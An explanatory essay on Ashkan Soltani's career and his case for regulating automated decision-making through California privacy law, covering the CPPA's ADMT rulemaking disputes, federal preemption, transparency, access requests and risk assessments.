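# Ashkan Soltani's Case for Regulating Automated Decisions through Privacy Law

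## Who Soltani is and what California asked his agency to regulate

Ashkan Soltani, a technologist and privacy researcher, was the first executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, now also called CalPrivacy) from October 2021 to January 2025. The agency writes and enforces rules under California's consumer privacy law. Under Soltani, it drafted some of the first American rules on automated decisions, such as using software to decide who gets a loan or a job interview.

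Soltani argues that a privacy regulator should oversee automated decisions because the software involved runs on personal information. That means information that identifies a person or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, including whatever a company infers about them. A privacy law therefore already covers much of what people now call AI, even without a separate AI statute. He favours remedies from the same body of law. Businesses should tell people when and how they automate decisions, give them a way to refuse, and collect, use and keep only the data that their stated purpose requires.

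### Career

Before he became a regulator, Soltani measured what companies did with data. In *About*, the biography on his website, he traces the Wall Street Journal series "What They Know" to *KnowPrivacy*, his master's thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. The series ran from 2010 to 2013 and documented how widely and covertly companies tracked people online. Soltani was its main technical consultant. He also co-wrote papers on "Flash cookies", tracking files that could remain after a user tried to delete ordinary cookies, and worked on Do Not Track, an early browser setting for refusing to be tracked from site to site.

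In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection regulator, hired Soltani as one of its first two technologists for privacy work. Soltani (2021), in *Testimony of Ashkan Soltani*, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he soon went from handling small parts of cases to working on nearly all of them, and that he helped bring the commission's first major cases against Twitter, Google and Facebook. He left in 2011 and later worked with the Washington Post on its reporting about the documents Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency. That reporting won a Pulitzer Prize in 2014.

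He then returned to the FTC as chief technologist, serving from September 2014 to December 2015, according to the agency. By his account, it had one other technologist when he returned and about ten when he left, with most of the growth in a new Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which studied algorithms among other subjects. He also came away critical of the law. He told the senators that in practice the FTC could act on privacy only after a company had made consumers an explicit promise and broken it. Data brokers, which trade in the records of people they never deal with, were especially hard to reach that way. This complaint partly explains why he put so much of his later effort into state law.

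Soltani then worked briefly at the White House under President Obama. Megan Smith, chief technology officer of the United States, hired him from the FTC in December 2015 to work on consumer privacy, the ethics of big data and the recruitment of technologists. This is according to his departure statement of 29 January 2016, which is the best evidence for the timing and appears in full in Techdirt's *Former FTC CTO Ashkan Soltani Denied Security Clearance* (2016). Boyd (2016), in *White House tech adviser denied security clearance*, dates the appointment to 16 December 2015. *7 Things You Should Know About California's Privacy Watchdog*, from the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, wrongly places the job in the Biden administration, though a 2019 USENIX conference biography, *Ashkan Soltani, Independent Researcher and Consultant*, already lists it.

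The job lasted about six weeks. The White House personnel security office denied him a clearance. Soltani declined to speculate about why, though Techdirt and others suspected the Snowden reporting was the reason. A White House official told MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, that he had been on detail from the FTC. That probably explains why Soltani says his FTC term ended in 2016, while the commission's list has it ending in December 2015.

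Over the next five years he worked as an expert for state enforcers, held a fellowship at Georgetown Law and helped write the two California laws that his agency later applied. The agency's board appointed him on 4 October 2021. He was the agency's first employee, and by the time he announced his departure the CPPA had about 45 staff in seven divisions. Since leaving he has worked as a consultant and expert on state and federal privacy matters, according to *Ashkan Soltani*, a profile by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

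### The statute and the agency

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 lets Californians find out what personal information a business holds about them and tell the business to delete it or stop selling it. On 3 November 2020 the state's voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that amended and extended the act and created the agency to run it. The act applies to businesses, but not to government bodies or many non-profits. A county office that ranks job applicants by computer therefore has no duties under these rules, though a supermarket chain large enough to be covered may have several.

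Proposition 24 also required officials to implement it with the aim of strengthening consumer privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation". Both sides of the later fight over automated decisions could cite that wording to support their position.

From the start, the amended act directed the agency to issue rules on people's rights to obtain information about a business's automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and to opt out of it. This assignment predated Soltani's time in office, but he had helped write the statute.

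Soltani had limited power over the final rules. A board of five governs the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members receive about $100 for each day of official work, so the staff do the full-time work. According to the CPPA's *Board Handbook* (2024), the executive director manages the staff and daily operations, serves at the board's pleasure, and can act in the agency's name between meetings if the board delegates that authority. The board cannot delegate its power to make rules. Soltani could therefore oversee the drafting, explain a draft and speak for the agency in public, but he had no vote. The attorney general keeps a separate power to enforce the act in court.

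### What counts as an automated decision

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for one job and uses software to score and rank the applicants. Whether California's rules apply depends on three definitions.

The scoring is "profiling", which the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define as automated processing of personal information to evaluate things about a person such as intelligence, ability or aptitude. Hiring is a "significant decision", the category that triggers the ADMT rules and also includes loans, housing, schooling and health care. Whether the ranking software is ADMT depends on what the recruiter does with the list.

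Under the adopted rules, ADMT is technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

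A recruiter who interviews the top ten applicants and never opens the other 290 files fails this test, at least for the 290, because the software has in effect rejected them. The same software falls outside the definition if the recruiter reads the applications, understands what the score measures and can overrule it. A recruiter who has formal authority to overrule the score but spends a few seconds on each file is somewhere in between. An outsider would struggle to tell which of these describes a given company. How much human involvement should exempt a system from the rules was among the most disputed points in the drafting.

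The definition also excludes a list of ordinary tools, including calculators, spellcheckers, databases and spreadsheets, as long as they do not replace human decision-making. A spreadsheet that stores applicants' details is therefore exempt, but one with a formula that automatically rejects applicants may not be.

If the software counts as ADMT, the company must notify applicants before using it, give them a way to opt out, and provide information about its use on request, subject to exceptions. The company must also conduct and document a risk assessment that weighs the privacy risks of its plans against the benefits.

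The agency spent most of two years working out those definitions in public, and finished after Soltani had left. It released its first draft on 27 November 2023. Bloomberg Law's *California Draft Rules for AI Decisions Let Consumers Opt Out* (2023) described the draft rules as potentially the first guardrails of their kind in the country. On 8 March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to move a revised draft towards formal rulemaking. It opened the formal process that November, with only Alastair Mactaggart, the real-estate developer who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, dissenting. Soltani announced his exit at the same meeting and left in January 2025. The board cut the draft back at the start of May and adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, with compliance on ADMT due from 2027. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated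 Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) described the adopted package as a pared-down version that followed strong industry pushback, and consumer and labour groups criticised it on those grounds.

The rules are limited evidence of Soltani's own opinions. A board on which he never sat settled the text now in force six months after he left. The board also repeatedly amended the earlier drafts, so while they are decent evidence of what the agency under him thought worth proposing, they are rather poor evidence of what he would have written alone.

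### The record of his views

Soltani has written little about AI under his own name. Most of his available statements on the subject are official, and some reflect his personal opinions more than others.

The Senate testimony of 29 September 2021 is the most personal of the substantial documents. Soltani gave it as an "independent technologist", five days before he started at the California agency. Its main subject is the FTC's shortage of staff and legal authority, but one passage is in tension with the argument he made later. He told the senators that algorithmic bias and recommendation algorithms "do not fit neatly into 'privacy' as a category". He wanted Congress to give the FTC a new bureau with a wider remit, named for technology and data protection.

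Soltani was probably objecting to a narrow idea of privacy and wanted a regulator that would follow the data wherever it led, which is close to his later position. The passage could also be read as an admission that privacy law is the wrong tool for automated decisions. He was discussing how to organise a federal agency, and the passage does not show that he thought the CCPA was enough to deal with biased algorithms. He has published other work in his own name, including an essay with Jeff Gary on online advertising and its effects on speech, but it is less relevant to this subject.

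Soltani's conference remarks and interviews from his agency years are more or less in his own words, though he was speaking as an official and other people usually did the reporting. The best-known example comes from a privacy professionals' conference in Washington on 3 April 2024. According to *CPPA Executive Director Remarks on Policy and Enforcement Priorities*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, Soltani said that the agency concentrates on harmful uses of personal information and so does not "touch on all of AI", then added that "there is no AI without PI" (personal information). The slogan is about as compact a statement of his case as exists, but it was published without the sentences around it. Summaries of this kind call for some care, since AdExchanger's article on his appearance at the same conference puts his White House job under the wrong president.

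Those remarks also show the limits of his position. He told the audience that the draft rules would "presumably" go to the board in July and then "hopefully" move into formal rulemaking, a step the board took in November. At board meetings, too, he spoke as the head of a staff that answered to the board.

The letters Soltani signed for the agency are careful and complete, but they state the agency's position and need the most caution as evidence of his own views. The handbook bars the chair, or anyone standing in for the chair, from presenting a view as the board's unless the board has adopted it. A signed letter is good evidence of what the agency held. Soltani's willingness to sign it is also some evidence that he agreed, but the board can dismiss its executive director at will, so he may have had other reasons to sign.

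This discounting can go too far. In the 2021 testimony, he had asked Congress not to let a federal privacy law displace stronger state laws. He had also suggested that the senators direct the FTC to accept the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends one refusal to every site a person visits, as a legally adequate way to opt out. The agency pressed for similar things once he was running it, so his personal and official views plainly overlap on those two subjects. On AI, there is no equally clear statement from before he took office to compare with his official ones.

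Soltani appears to have published no op-ed on AI in 2025 or 2026 and to have made no widely reported statement about it, so the record is mostly official and largely ends with his departure. He left about four months before the board made its cuts, and he does not seem to have said publicly whether he would defend California's final rules.

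## Whether existing privacy law already reaches AI

Soltani argued the point most directly in his April 2024 talk at a conference hosted by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Inside Privacy reported his line "there is no AI without PI" as a plain observation. IAPP (2024) published a longer version, in which he joked that there is no AI without personal information or intellectual property, then added, "We don't touch the IP, but we will address the PI." The longer version is easier to defend because it allows for AI that uses no personal information.

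His argument in the talk comes to this:

1. Companies build AI systems out of personal information or intellectual property.
2. The agency regulates what businesses do with personal information. It does not regulate intellectual property.
3. The CCPA orders the agency to write rules on people's rights of access to, and opt-out from, automated decision-making technology, "including profiling".
4. The agency can therefore regulate AI that puts personal information to harmful use, though not all of AI.

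The legal argument depends on the third step, because a regulator's power has to come from a statute, not from facts about what AI is made of. Even if half of all AI used no personal information, the agency would still have its mandate over the other half. The word "harmful" is Soltani's interpretation and does not come from the mandate. In the agency's drafts, the closest thing to a test of harm was whether the business was making a significant decision, such as granting a loan.

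### Two test cases

Software that forecasts floods from river gauges may endanger a whole town if it fails, but it cannot be ADMT because it processes no information about particular people. Soltani conceded cases like this when he said that the agency does not regulate all of AI.

Language models trained on the public web are a harder case. They learn many facts about named people that most readers would call personal information but that often fall outside the CCPA's definition. That definition, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), excludes publicly available information, including anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also excludes aggregate data and data that a business has stripped of links to individuals. The slogan is therefore less true under the statute's definition than in ordinary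 speech.

Soltani's own example supports his case better. In 2024 he signed two letters to Congress about the American Privacy Rights Act, a proposed federal privacy law. He described a hypothetical business that infers from someone's social media posts and address that the person is LGBT. In the April letter, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024), he argued that the federal draft would leave that inference unprotected. The draft exempted inferences from public information unless the business combined them with other protected data or they revealed something on the draft's list of sensitive data, which omitted sexual orientation. The business would not have to disclose, correct or delete the inference.

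The CCPA lists sexual orientation as sensitive. It also counts an inference as personal information when a business draws it to build a profile of someone. Soltani cited a 2022 opinion in which California's attorney general applied this rule to inferences from public sources, so a company that uses only public posts can still end up holding personal information. This is a strength of using privacy law here, because the inference may do more harm than any of the facts behind it.

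The ADMT rules apply only if the business then makes a significant decision without human involvement, and the CPPA regulations do not count advertising as a significant decision. A company that guesses a person's orientation to choose adverts therefore has the CCPA's ordinary duties over the guess, but not the special ones for automated decisions.

The CCPA reaches AI in two ways. Its general rights over personal information apply whatever technology a business uses, and its mandate on automated decisions goes further for a smaller set of systems. Most of the dispute was over the mandate, but there was also a question of whether the general rights still apply once personal information has gone into a model.

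### Personal information inside a model

AB 1008, which took effect on 1 January 2025 according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*, partly answers that question. It amends the CCPA to provide that personal information can exist in various formats, including paper documents, vinyl records and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

A business therefore cannot refuse a request just because the data are now in a model, if the model can output them. The amendment creates no new rights and gives the agency no new powers. It also keeps the exclusions for public and deidentified information, so a model that can output a celebrity's published biography may still contain nothing that the act protects.

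Maureen Mahoney, deputy director of policy at Soltani's agency, advised its board in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) to support the bill as a "helpful reiteration of existing law". She reasoned that personal information in an AI system is still personal information, so businesses must already minimise it and answer requests to see, correct or delete it. She cited Indiana University researchers who gave ChatGPT's programming interface the names and email addresses of New York Times reporters and found that later queries could retrieve such details.

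In a letter asking the governor to veto the bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and allied industry groups called it inaccurate and misleading to treat an AI system as a format (CCIA, 2024). They had a point about the analogy, since the owner of a video tape can find a recording on it and erase it, whereas a model spreads what it has learned across its parameters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* treats whether generative models "contain" personal information as still an open question after the amendment. The statute avoids that question by using a test based on what a system can output. That test is more practical, but the text does not settle how much effort someone may spend extracting the information, or what happens when a model produces a plausible but wrong address.

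Deleting personal data from an AI model is difficult in practice. Two years before AB 1008, Stanford HAI's *Regulating AI Through Data Privacy* (2022), by Jennifer King and Eli MacKinnon, urged California to cover data embedded in models. King and MacKinnon acknowledged that a person's data continue to influence a model until someone retrains it without them, sometimes at significant cost. They pointed to "approximate deletion", a technique that their Stanford colleague James Zou helped develop to cancel the effect of particular data without full retraining. AB 1008 does not specify whether approximate deletion would satisfy a deletion request.

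### The dispute over the mandate

The draft rules presented to the board in March 2024 defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. A score would meet the last part of this definition if a human reviewer used it as a primary factor in the decision.

According to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, Alastair Mactaggart told the board that the draft would count a lending decision as automated even when a person examined the loan and the various computer outputs. "And that's crazy," he said. He thought the definition went beyond both the statute and European law and would cover practically all software. His example is a good one, because lenders use computed scores so routinely that the draft could have classified ordinary lending as automated decision-making.

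Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, answered, "Significant decisions. Not every decision." Her answer addresses the complaint about all software but not the loan officer example, because a loan is a significant decision. Vinhcent Le, who had worked on the draft, responded to that example by arguing that Californians most needed to know how decisions about loans, jobs and school places were made, especially people who felt the system had worked against them. If anything, he thought the draft was too weak, because a company could always claim that its software had not *substantially* facilitated the decision. More than 20 unions and digital-rights groups made the same complaint, according to KQED's *California Privacy Agency Advances AI Rules to Protect Consumer Data*.

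Mactaggart replied that nobody was arguing against a just society but that the board was "getting far afield from privacy". The main disagreement seems to me to be about what privacy means. A loan officer's use of a score raises no privacy problem if privacy means keeping information out of the wrong hands, but it does if privacy includes control over how others use information to judge a person.

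Lydia de la Torre, who cast the other vote against the draft, warned that if the agency exceeded its powers, it would face extensive litigation and could lose both the rules and the authority that voters had given it. Her argument could apply even if the draft was lawful, because a small agency with a plausible but contestable reading of its mandate may still do better to claim less authority.

The California Chamber of Commerce made the most detailed legal objection. In CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), it pointed out that Proposition 24 never mentions "artificial intelligence" and argued that the phrase "automated decisionmaking technology" limits the rules to systems that are automated and that make a decision. The Chamber reasoned that a decision is not automated if a person can overturn the result, and that software does not make a decision if it only supports one. Its example was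 a program that spots missing parts in a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them.

The Chamber also denied that voters had created a separate right to opt out of ADMT. It argued that the agency could only explain how the existing opt-outs, from the sale and sharing of data and from some uses of sensitive data, apply when a business uses ADMT. It added that lawmakers had failed to enact several similar proposals, including AB 2930, a 2024 bill that would have required impact assessments for automated decisions and given enforcement to the state's Civil Rights Department. The Chamber said an unelected board should not adopt by regulation what the Legislature had declined to pass.

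The absence of the term "artificial intelligence" matters little, since a law about a use of technology need not name every technology used that way. The argument that supporting a decision is different from making one is much stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "including profiling". Profiling includes predictions about a person, which are not decisions, so voters seem to have approved a mandate that covers more than machines that decide alone. The Chamber's account of the opt-out is a possible reading of that mandate, but under it the voters' instruction would add little, because the existing opt-outs apply to personal information whatever technology handles it.

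In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency defended its position by noting that the mandate is not limited to "solely" automated decisions and that the CCPA separately allows whatever further rules the act's purposes require. The Chamber relied on Mactaggart's recollection that the drafters of Proposition 24 had deliberately left automated decisions out of the provisions on risk assessment. Mactaggart is a good witness to what the campaign intended, but Soltani also helped write the measure, and voters approved only its text.

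Elected officials then took up the objection. In the Members of the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), 18 legislators told the board that it had no authority to regulate any AI and put the cost of the whole package at $3.5 billion in its first year, with 98,000 initial job losses. In an April 2025 letter quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that the agency could meet its obligations under Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". He added that his office had been raising concerns with agency staff for a year, so the pressure began while Soltani was still in charge. Jake Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California replied, as Soltani might have, that rules on AI are part of privacy law because they govern people's control over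 the use of information about them.

King and MacKinnon, who supported applying privacy law to AI, raised a different problem. Proposition 24 borrowed its language on automated decisions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, but left out the GDPR's limit to decisions with legal consequences. They thought the California text could therefore apply both to a car-rental website that checks a customer's age and to a system that calculates someone's insurance risk.

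They were writing in January 2022, before the agency had drafted anything, and the later focus on significant decisions largely addressed their concern. But the European rule is also limited to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The agency's 2024 draft had no such limit, so Mactaggart could fairly say that it went further than Europe.

At the March 2024 meeting, Soltani mostly questioned who was making these legal points rather than answering them. He regretted that about 90% of the comments so far had come from "lobby groups and some advocacy groups, but a lot of industry groups", as quoted by Consumer Watchdog. Later reports said that 90% came from business, but his figure also included advocacy groups. The figure helps explain which objections the board heard most often, but it has no bearing on whether the Chamber had read the statute correctly.

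### The narrower definition

The critics won most of what they wanted in May 2025, after Soltani had left. The board replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", deleted the term "artificial intelligence" and dropped behavioural advertising from the draft. According to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90% of the businesses that the earlier draft would have covered. The legislators' $3.5 billion estimate covered the full package, including cybersecurity audits, so it probably does not measure the same costs as the staff's figures.

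The 2024 draft would have treated the loan officer in Mactaggart's example as using ADMT if the officer relied mainly on a score. The adopted rules do so only if the officer's review is too cursory to count as human involvement.

Consumer and labour groups replied that people tend to defer to computers even when free to overrule them. Some commenters warned that employers had already used token human involvement to get around a New York City law on hiring software. Others asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources to do the job. The California Privacy Protection Agency declined, reasoning that a reviewer who must analyse an output necessarily needs time to do so, and insisted that a business could not exempt itself from the rules by self-certification. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but someone has to check that businesses comply. Soltani had argued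 at the 2024 conference that the agency needed auditors because compliance with some privacy duties is "very hard to read from the outside".

The narrowed rules may also cover less than the statute requires. Profiling now counts as ADMT only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system that predicts how well employees will perform and gives the predictions to a manager who considers them carefully is profiling on any ordinary reading, yet it falls outside the rules. The same statutory wording is evidence against both the Chamber's narrow reading and the definition the board adopted.

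The board had retreated on how much human involvement should exempt a business, but the agency kept to Soltani's basic claim that privacy law covers personal information in any system that uses it. One commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by relabelling their algorithms as AI, since the text no longer used that term. The agency answered that the rules cover any technology that fits the definition, including AI, and that the CCPA protects personal information whether or not the text mentions AI.

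### Preemption

All of this depends on Congress leaving state law in place. Soltani opposed preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, throughout his time at the agency. In August 2022 he criticized an earlier federal bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. He said in a press release from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) that Congress should pass a law that "sets a floor, not a ceiling, on privacy rights". The agency's board had voted unanimously to oppose the bill and any other that would preempt the CCPA.

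He developed the case in his 2024 letters, noting that federal privacy laws on medical records, financial data and credit reports already let states add stronger protections, and that California has done so without obvious harm to its economy. States also move faster. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's June letter, *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), he argued that if the 2022 bill had passed, California could probably never have adopted its 2023 law letting people delete their records from all registered data brokers in one step. In April he had warned that a preemptive statute could freeze protections for thirty years. For AI, this is the most persuasive part of his case, because an agency can revise its rules as the technology changes, while Congress seldom revisits a privacy law.

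The argument for one national standard is that companies should not have to follow a different law in every state, and that people in states with no privacy law need protection too. De la Torre gave a small example of the burden on companies at the March 2024 board meeting. She complained that California's test for reusing data differed from the one shared by Colorado and Europe, so companies had to work out two tests when one would be enough, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024).

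Soltani answered that companies can comply with California's rules without breaking other states' laws, and that some had promised to extend California's protections nationwide. He also doubted that the federal bill would deliver uniformity, because the FTC would have approved compliance plans designed by different businesses, which could leave consumers to navigate hundreds or thousands of procedures. This is a fair criticism of that bill, but a better-drafted one could avoid the problem. His argument is weaker for people in states without a privacy law, who might gain from a federal statute even if it left Californians worse off.

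Neither bill became law, and the pressure for preemption has since moved from privacy to AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. As of late 2026, the CCPA and its ADMT rules remain in force. If Congress preempted only "AI regulation," Soltani's argument could help or hurt California's rules. They might survive if courts regard them as privacy rules, but the more successfully the agency argues that privacy law governs AI, the easier it becomes to treat them as AI regulation.

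## Transparency: making automated decisions visible

People can use their legal rights over automated decisions only if they find out that a computer was involved. Soltani had worked on that problem for more than a decade before California adopted its rules, starting with an investigation of online prices.

### The Staples investigation

In December 2012 the Wall Street Journal published an article by Soltani and two of its reporters about websites that showed different prices to different visitors. Their best-known example was the office-supply chain Staples. The team simulated visits to its website from more than 42,000 US ZIP codes and checked the price of a stapler 20 times from each, according to TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal* (2012). Repeated checks were needed because the site could show more than one price in the same area.

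WORLD's *Only deal in town* reported that the same Swingline stapler cost $15.79 in one town and $14.29 in another. The team also tested more than 1,000 randomly selected products. About a third varied in price, and the discounted prices were 8% lower on average, according to a summary by Palisades Hudson, a financial advisory firm.

Customers generally saw the lower price if a competing office-supply store was nearby. The areas that tended to get the discount also had higher average incomes. A rule that cuts prices only near competitors can produce that result without any data on income, because rival chains may prefer to open shops in richer areas. Poorer customers then pay more on average, though nobody intended that.

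The Journal inferred this rule from the pattern of prices. Staples confirmed only that its prices varied by geography because of "a variety of factors", including the costs of doing business, so its intentions remain unknown. The practice was probably legal. California's new ADMT rules would not require Staples to explain it, because pricing a stapler is not a "significant decision" under those rules.

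### Algorithmic transparency at the FTC

Soltani made "algorithmic transparency" one of his goals as the FTC's chief technologist. In a 2015 interview with International Business Times (*FTC Chief Technologist Ashkan Soltani On Algorithmic Transparency*), he gave two reasons for it: people might not know they were dealing with an algorithm, and the algorithm might be biased.

The interviewer raised the usual objection that companies cannot reveal how their algorithms work without giving away trade secrets. Soltani replied that they need not hand over their source code. They could test their systems for bias and report the results, or outside researchers could test them, as he had done with Staples. He wanted a framework for this in sensitive areas such as credit, housing, jobs and health care, which is close to California's later list of significant decisions. He said Google had studied its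 own hiring, found gender bias and could then correct for it. By the end of the interview, he conceded that "accountability" might have been a better word than "transparency".

Testing answers the trade-secret objection well, because a tester only needs to vary a system's inputs and record its outputs. But the Staples study had taken "months and months and months", and Soltani wanted the FTC to employ people who did such work all the time. That was his aim for the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which the FTC created in March 2015 to replace a smaller mobile technology unit.

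Brill (2015), a commissioner at the same agency, doubted that regulators could keep up. In *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, she recalled that the FTC had spent nearly four years on a single question, the use of credit scores to price car insurance, and said that this approach "doesn't scale". Like Soltani, she wanted companies to check their own systems for discriminatory effects. She warned that transparency "is not the whole answer" because consumers cannot do this work themselves. Self-testing does scale, but it requires the public to trust what companies report about their own results.

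### Four kinds of transparency

People use "transparency" for at least four different things, and Soltani favoured different ones at different times.

| Kind | What it could do for a job applicant | Soltani's position |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell her that software will score her application | Named people's ignorance of algorithms as a problem in 2015; oversaw draft rules on notice from 2023 |
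| Explanation | Tell her how the software reached her score | Raised it in 2023 as a question for the rules to answer |
| Outside testing | Let researchers find a pattern across many applicants | Did it in 2012 and argued for it in 2015 |
| Inspection | Let a regulator see records that she and the researchers cannot | Argued for it in 2024 |

In a 2023 radio interview, Marketplace's *California's data protection law expands to cover employees*, Soltani asked what information about an automated decision would be "meaningful" to a consumer, and how anyone verified and tested the systems. He did not propose an answer to either question because his agency was only starting to collect comments on the subject.

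None of the four can fully replace the others. Staples could have truthfully told a shopper that local competition affected her price, but she still would not have known that poorer areas paid more. Someone had to compare prices across thousands of places to find that out. Outside testing is also limited, because a tester can request prices from a website repeatedly but can't apply for the same job 42,000 times.

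### What a rejected applicant can find out

In the earlier example, a company ranks 300 applicants by computer and never opens 290 of the files. Suppose one of those 290 people applies in March 2027, after the duty to comply with the ADMT rules begins on 1 January.

The company must give her a prominent notice when it collects her details, or earlier. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the notice has to cover:

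- which categories of personal information affect the software's output
- what kind of output it produces, and whether that is the only factor in the decision
- what part a human plays
- her rights to obtain information and to opt out, where an opt-out applies, and what the company does instead for people who use it.

She may well not read it. A business can put all this in the privacy notice it already provides, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, and few people study those before applying for a job. Marketplace's host recalled Soltani saying that the privacy labels in app stores were pretty meaningless unless people could easily opt out. The agency is still working on the problem. Its board set aside the first afternoon of its November meeting for the challenges of notices and disclosures, according to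 CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026).

An unread notice still has some value, because it puts the company's account of its system on record. A regulator can check that account against what the company does, much as the FTC could act when companies broke explicit promises. CalPrivacy can also punish a company that omits a required notice. It has already fined a national retailer $1.35 million, partly for failing to tell job applicants about their privacy rights, according to Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2026) in *CalPrivacy's New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit*.

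If the company rejects her and she asks about the decision, California requires it to tell her the software's purpose, how it processed her information, what output it produced about her and how the company used that output. In Colorado, whose own law on automated decisions takes effect on the same day, the company would have to give her a plain-language description of the software's role after a rejection, even if she didn't ask.

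Suppose a job applicant learns that the software scored her 41 out of 100 and gave weight to gaps in her employment. If it has her dates wrong, this information is very useful because she can use the CCPA's general right to correct them, although the ADMT rules themselves do not mention correction. If the dates are right, she knows one thing that counted against her but perhaps not whether it decided the outcome, and there may be no short, true explanation of a score that combines hundreds of factors. She also cannot tell from one score whether the software marks down women who took time off to raise children, because that would require comparing applicants.

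Trade secrets are a stronger objection here than to the bias tests Soltani proposed in 2015. An access response has to describe how the software works, including its parameters, and a vendor has good reason to keep that description vague.

A job applicant may receive no notice. A recruiter may really have reviewed her file, in which case the software was not automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) and the company owed her no special notice, or the company may have broken the rules. She cannot tell which, but she can still use the CCPA's general right to ask what personal information the company holds about her.

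### Access requests to AI companies

Businesses have had to answer those general requests for years. To test how they respond, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Southern California (USC) sent access requests to prominent generative AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Among other things, the researchers asked for the personal information about them that the companies had used as training data. None of the responses addressed that part of the request, according to Jaiyesimi and Wang in *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. The researchers also found problems with how the companies verified requesters' identities.

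Jaiyesimi and Wang, law students at New York University, drafted a comment urging the agency to affirm that Californians have a right to know whether a business trained generative AI on their information. They do not say how many requests the researchers sent, so readers cannot tell how often companies ignore the question. The companies might also have had a lawful reason to withhold some of the data, such as the CCPA's exclusion of publicly available information. But Jaiyesimi and Wang argue that a business must then explain why it is exempt, and a reply that ignores the question does not explain this. The researchers' test suggests that a right of access may be of little use unless someone checks the answers.

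### Risk assessments

The adopted rules also require a business to write a risk assessment before it uses ADMT for a significant decision. The assessment must include the purpose, the data, the benefits, the possible harms and their causes, the planned safeguards, and the names of the people who reviewed or approved it. Businesses must also assess other risky activities, such as selling personal information or using it to train software for significant decisions. They have until the end of 2027 to assess activities they began before 2026.

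Soltani had earlier asked companies for a different exercise. In *Abusability Testing*, a talk at a USENIX conference, Soltani (2019) urged technologists to consider how people might use their products for harm. According to SoS-VO's *Security Isn't Enough. Silicon Valley Needs 'Abusability' Testing*, a summary of Wired's coverage, he wanted companies to take this as seriously as security and to include abuse by ordinary users as well as hackers, whether deliberate or not.

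Abusability tests and risk assessments are both ways for a company to look for harm in advance, but the test covers what other people might do with a product, while the assessment covers what the business itself plans to do with personal information. The maker of the ranking software might test whether a recruiter could use it to screen out older applicants. The employer would have to identify possible harms to applicants in its risk assessment, but Manatt's summary of the required contents does not include trying to produce those harms through testing. An exception for hiring software brings the rules closer to Soltani's 2015 proposal. It excuses a business from offering an opt-out only if the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, which gives a business that relies on the exception a reason to test the software.

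When the agency's board narrowed the draft in May 2025, Brandie Nonnecke, then a board member, warned that if the agency left industry to define what a risk assessment looks like, companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded", LAist reported. The final rules partly meet her concern by specifying what an assessment must contain and letting the agency and the attorney general demand the full report on 30 days' notice. But the company still judges how serious each risk is and whether the benefits outweigh it. Businesses do not have to send the agency any summary information until April 2028, so until then the agency will see an assessment only if it asks for one.

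### Inspection by the agency

Soltani gave the 2024 privacy conference another reason for auditing companies, besides the difficulty of judging compliance from the outside. Data was increasingly moving between businesses, where the agency could measure it only by "providing subpoenas or requests", according to IAPP.

The method he had used on Staples cannot detect those hidden flows. Outsiders can still catch a company when the evidence reaches their own browsers. In April 2026, The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reported that researchers had found Google, Facebook and Microsoft ignoring data controls that California requires. But if an employer's software supplier buys applicants' records from a data broker, nothing about the purchase appears on an applicant's screen.

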